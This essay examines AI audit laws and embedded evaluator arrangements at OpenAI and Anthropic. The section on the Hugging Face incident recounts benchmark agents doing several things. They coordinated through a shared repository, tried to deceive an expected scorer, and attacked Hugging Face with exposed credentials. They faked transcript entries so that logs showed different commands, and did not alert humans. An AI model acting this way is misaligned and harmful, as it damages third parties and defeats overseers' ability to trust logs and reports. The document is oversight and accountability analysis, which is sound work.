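Defenders of mandatory audits can accept most of this and reply that voluntary access is worse, because a developer can withdraw it when it matters most. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations after its own models had broken into other companies. It may have had good reasons, but outsiders then had more cause than usual to look. Voluntary evaluation also leaves out developers that never volunteer, and reckless companies have the least reason to do so.

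The PCAOB's experience in China supports this reply. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept its inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, and negotiation achieved little. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove those companies from American exchanges if the obstruction continued. In December 2022 the board announced that it had complete access for the first time. The threat worked because losing access to the American stock market would have hurt those companies far more than letting inspectors read the files, whereas a $1 million fine puts no such pressure on a frontier developer.

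The objections about immature science and scarce evaluators are relevant to what a law should require first. Legislators can require access, honest reporting and publication now, because those don't depend on settled science. It makes sense to wait before making a model's release depend on passing a particular test. Amodei proposed such a requirement in June 2026, comparing frontier models to airliners, but the FAA can certify a wing because engineers agree on how wings fail. Waiting is also risky, because a dangerous model may arrive before there are good tests, and a regulator with emergency power to block a release could use it without a perfect test.

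The lead sponsors of the state laws in New York, Illinois and California expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on developers to agree immediately on a joint framework, verifiable by third parties, for pacing their work. The first Illinois audit was then still at least 16 months away.

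### What a law can secure

A law can require a developer to admit an evaluator, give the evaluator a right of access to documents and staff, and forbid the developer to punish people who talk to the evaluator. It can also require publication by a fixed date and prevent the developer from choosing its evaluator, although none of the American laws does the latter. These measures work only if a developer loses more by refusing than by complying, which may be true in Europe but probably isn't in Illinois.

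Nobody has a valid test for scheming, so a law can't supply one. A law also can't ensure good judgement, because an auditor can follow every rule about payment, rotation and cooling-off periods and still be wrong about whether a safety argument is convincing. Legislators can only make bad judgement easier to notice, by requiring auditors to publish their reasoning and paying someone to check it. They could also fund research on better tests, which Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to do together.

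Illinois could fix several of the gaps in its law before January 2028 without further research. The legislature could require that the attorney general receive the unredacted report. It could give auditors the right to state whether a redaction affects their conclusions, and fixed terms of several years so that a developer could not replace one after a bad report. It could also set the fine as a share of revenue. At the European maximum of 3%, the smallest company the law covers would risk a $15 million fine for refusing an audit.

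## The Hugging Face investigation and the first embedded evaluations

OpenAI let outsiders investigate its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic both took in embedded evaluators. The best evidence so far on whether embedded evaluation can produce credible findings is how much the evaluators could find out under the terms they agreed to.

### What the agents did

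In early July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each task gives an AI agent a target program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to use that vulnerability to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way, so many of the agents had impossible tasks.

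OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal repository. On 8 July one agent began using it to leave messages for the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

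Many of the agents were trying to get a passing score on an impossible task. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, and reject any flag obtained that way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

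The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets, gained the ability to run their own code on the company's servers and moved further into its systems. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

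Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents.

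Agents also falsified their own records. They developed a technique that made a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain entries faked this way. The fakes the investigators noticed were small and obvious tests. Even so, an evaluator can no longer assume that a log is accurate just because the developer hasn't edited it.

### Two days that became six

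On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents like this. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which training had produced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

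The next day METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrow investigation. It covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the answer was yes. The question was reasonable, but it was also the one most likely to spread the blame.

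OpenAI also set the period covered, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and how the agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them as a METR contractor. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

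| Visit | Transcripts available | What the team could do |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Describe parts of the attack, without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Put events in order, and discover that most of the activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Follow the agents' large joint projects and discover the faked entries |

After the first visit, the investigators gave OpenAI a choice between providing much broader data and letting them publish with the gaps clearly described. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that collecting everything would take much longer.

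During the second visit, the investigators measured the gaps in the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They found the agent that wrote the message for only three of those 15. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the investigators could understand. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and thought they had found the agents that wrote six more.

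OpenAI deserves credit for giving the team three times as long as it had promised and for confirming a finding that made its own first datasets look poor. But each extension was OpenAI's decision. If it had stopped inviting the team back after the first visit, the public account would have been based on less than a third of the activity and would probably not have mentioned the faked entries.

The investigators needed time to search a second time, as well as more data, to find the faked entries. An earlier AI search for deception had overlooked them, and if the fakes were spread evenly, about 20 of the first 285 transcripts would have contained some.

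### Analysis by unreliable agents

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they had averaged only a million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

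These agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They could also be too charitable. When an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, the agent summarising the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents, so Wijk and colleagues were partly relying on a model to report on other copies of itself. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. The rest were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had since shut down and encrypted. The investigators couldn't query it to test how it would have behaved in other circumstances.

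The broad story is probably right, because the investigators read many of the messages themselves and the main events left traces in several places. The counts of motives and attempted deceptions are less certain. For example, AI agents judged that 97 of 100 attackers were interested in the scorer, and the investigators didn't have time to check those judgements carefully.

### Redactions, and an admission in a footnote

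OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report contained over 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how the research model was trained and how often the agents' systems had reset themselves.

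The team submitted six versions of the report between 1 and 21 August. In response to OpenAI's comments, it corrected errors and revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. It published the report on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI published its account of the incident. The team hadn't seen that account or agreed to check it, so METR's involvement wasn't an endorsement of what OpenAI wrote about its safeguards or fixes.

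The report opens with METR's usual statement that OpenAI made no other important redactions. But outsiders cannot tell how much changes in emphasis and tone softened the report.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues said they wanted to keep good relationships with developers and avoid discouraging companies from sharing information about incidents. They knew their report might make developers less willing to call in outsiders again, and wrote that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

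Evaluators have reason to soften their reports in this way when access depends on goodwill, and here even evaluators whom OpenAI wasn't paying acknowledged doing so. Their motive was partly public-spirited, because they also wanted to protect other people's chances of conducting future investigations. This falls short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, since nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI set out to create this worry. But readers don't know which judgement calls the worry affected. Few evaluators would have admitted to it, and it would be a mistake to trust a report more because it lacks such a footnote.

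The investigation did best on access. The team got raw reasoning from more than a thousand transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Its record on independence is mixed. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. It also needed OpenAI to raise its usage limits and switch off filters that kept blocking material about hacking, which only OpenAI could do.

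Protection was the weakest point. The team could return only when OpenAI invited it, and about five weeks after publication OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been METR's main technical contact. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer in a separate exercise, which Soni and Mehraj reported in October.

### What METR asked for in October

By October both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised employee-like access, and METR set out what evaluators would need in practice. It proposed an alignment assessment that would broadly survey a developer's AI agents to establish the worst outcomes their misbehaviour could plausibly cause. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

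Under the proposal, as quoted in Mother Jones, access to code and infrastructure should ideally be "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include the code used for training and the company's simulation tools. METR also asked developers that month to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access.

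This is a more useful definition of "employee-like" than the pledges gave, because employees have very different levels of access. A receptionist can't open the same files as the head of safety research. Comparing the evaluator with an employee who studies the same question gives both sides a standard they can check. If a researcher investigating deception at the company can read a certain log, the evaluator should be able to read it too.

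### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic announced its arrangement with Faculty in September. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Faculty's specialists will test models and safeguards, observe models during training and speak directly to employees, with access "comparable to an employee's". Anthropic said details were still being worked out. In mid-October Reuters reported that all of Anthropic's evaluator partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

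Anthropic and Accenture, Faculty's parent company, also expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand capacity for this work. Far more evaluation is needed, but a firm investing alongside Anthropic has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with it. Accenture will do similar work for other developers, so that part of its business need not depend mainly on any one developer.

METR's team of six got its access on 15 October and is the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier. Reports differ on how Anthropic restricts customers' data, legally privileged documents and model architecture. Reuters wrote that these were off limits to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch, describe them as material that Anthropic may redact from METR's reports.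 The difference matters for architecture because some new designs may hide more of a model's reasoning, and an evaluator that can see the design but not publish it can at least warn of a problem.

Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected METR to spend most of its time just keeping up with the company's documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

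Krell is right about staff numbers. In the Hugging Face investigation, three people couldn't read the records of a single incident. But six people who can choose where to look may find more than sixty who must wait for the company to send them files. Bank examiners can also stay without the bank's consent, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on the company's August report. METR did the review under much older terms, with none of the new access, and worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it altogether, but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. METR stated these terms at the top of the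 review, which kept readers who had just learned of its employee-level access from assuming that the review was a product of it.

SecureBio, in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the same risk report. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face, which would be an unusual evaluator because a rival developer's agents had attacked it. Hugging Face therefore knows better than most what such an attack looks like to the victim.

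### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own embedded evaluators on 16 November, the day California sued it. It linked its agreements with the evaluators to its commitments under the White House Accord and promised them "deep access" to some of the resources its researchers use, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Most of the terms below come from Zvi's quotations and summaries.

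| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its own tests miss? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | What can a model's internals reveal about problems in training? |
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | None given | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | None given |
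| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Internal models and systems |
| Interviews | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | None listed | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
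| Publication | Two reports, which OpenAI may redact | No details given | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI |

Apollo's published terms are the most detailed. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, so Apollo's conclusion about internal use will depend heavily on what counts as an attempt at subversion. Apollo can report questions it was unable to assess, and OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

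METR can set its own priorities, but only within one reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's October proposal. The run is OpenAI's largest so far, so it is a sensible place to begin. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and METR can learn little about any other experimental models the company has by assessing one run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle to a broader test of monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

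Transluce will assess how good OpenAI's alignment tests are, which affects how much to trust the company's published results. It can share what it learns about internal-only models with OpenAI but not with the public, even if those models do worse than the released ones. The follow-up planned for 2027 would also cover how test results influence OpenAI's decisions to release a model, which is probably the most valuable subject in any of the four agreements.

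### Talking to employees at OpenAI

OpenAI picks which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved.

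Apollo also can't publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for two weeks because it raised too many false alarms. If Apollo can see the gap in the monitoring records, it can publish the finding. If the records are missing, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said, and if OpenAI declines, the public learns only that the company wouldn't confirm something relevant.

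This rule has some justification, because engineers misremember things and repeat rumours, and a careful evaluator would want a second source anyway. Reporting a refusal to readers is also much better than silence. But the rule leaves the company in control of the evidence when no document exists. Asking for confirmation would also reveal to OpenAI what somebody had told Apollo, and in a small team that may be enough to identify the person. After the October dismissals, employees would have good reason not to tell Apollo such things.

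Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, which is closer to what METR asked for.

### How far the terms fall short of the pledge

None of the four agreements gives employee-like access as METR defines it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service its staff use to discuss their work. She asked people to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

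Slack messages could be the best record of what people at OpenAI knew and when. They also contain gossip, personal matters and trade secrets, so OpenAI had a reason to leave them out of a pilot, though it could have offered searches of particular channels instead.

All three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside evaluators were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already committed to employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a dispute with the company, but they saw these negotiations from the inside, and the published terms support their main point.

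Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams, and that it sets different terms for each evaluator. The magazine argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what evaluators examine. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations. The magazine's standard is fair, but Anthropic would fail parts of it too, since it chooses its evaluators and gives them different terms.

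I think the most important criticism is Zvi's point that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic listed such checks as one purpose of embedded evaluation when it announced its work with Faculty. OpenAI's compliance is also central to California's lawsuit, and evaluators could check much of it with existing methods.

### The case for starting small

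OpenAI's main defence is that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. It calls these agreements a first phase, expects to deepen the relationships and says it will share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI also argues that different investigations need different arrangements, since only some require long periods on site with sensitive systems.

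The Hugging Face investigation gives this argument some support. It began with two days of access to a small selection of transcripts and ended with access to nearly all of them, apparently because both sides learned what the work required. It also makes sense to set different terms for different questions, since Goodfire needs to see inside models, while Transluce mainly needs the tests and their results.

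But a staged start is a better reason for narrow questions than for restricted conversations, since employees can talk privately to an evaluator without a technical standard. A month earlier, Anthropic had given METR much wider access without waiting for standards, so the lack of standards can't fully explain OpenAI's limits. OpenAI could make its case much more convincing by publishing dates for the next phases and the conditions for widening access.

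Evaluators had reasons to accept imperfect terms. After the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues wrote that bringing in outsiders early was very valuable and that OpenAI had set a strong precedent. An evaluator that refused anything less than full access would learn nothing, and the developer could choose a less demanding evaluator instead.

Cotra (2026) gave a broader reason in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay written in a personal capacity in September. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" gets ahead of the science. Companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. On this view, the first need is to make more evidence public, so even a narrow assessment has value, provided its results are published.

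Both texts predate the November agreements, so they don't explain why any evaluator signed one. But Cotra's argument is a good way to judge the agreements. Apollo's narrow scope seems tolerable under it, because Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions, while the ban on Transluce's internal-only results seems worse. The argument is a weaker defense of the limits on interviews, since staff are also a source of evidence.

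### The engagements compared

Freedom from capture is the hardest condition to judge this early, because evaluators usually come to share a company's outlook gradually. The Hugging Face footnote is a warning sign, but it concerns a six-day visit. An embedded team that spends months among friendly colleagues will face a subtler version of the same pressure. The engagements already differ considerably on the other four conditions.

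| Engagement | Independence | Deep access | Control over findings | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI chose the team but paid no fee | Good on the agents' behaviour, none on causes or fixes | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general terms | Return only by invitation |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it; METR takes no developers' money | Closest to an employee's | No veto; METR can dispute redactions in public | Staff know what they may share |
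| Faculty at Anthropic | Weak, since Anthropic pays it and is investing with its parent | Promised, with details unsettled in October | More limited than METR's | Much other business to lose |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication | Hopes for a higher tier |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it | Deep on four claims | Fairly strong, except for what staff say | OpenAI learns of unplanned conversations |
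| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it; METR takes no developers' money | Deep on one training run | Unclear | No interviews listed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it | Deep on one set of tests | Nothing public on internal-only models | Approved staff only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Weak, since it resembles contract work | Deep on models' internals | Mainly reports to OpenAI | Little public criticism to punish |

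Since METR works inside both companies, its reports could show what evaluators miss because of OpenAI's restrictions. If METR's most important findings at Anthropic start with a remark from an employee or a document outside the original question, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that its evaluators don't need such leads. If the findings come almost entirely from transcripts and monitoring records, OpenAI's narrower access will look more reasonable. METR should therefore record how it came across each major finding, and both developers should let it publish that record.
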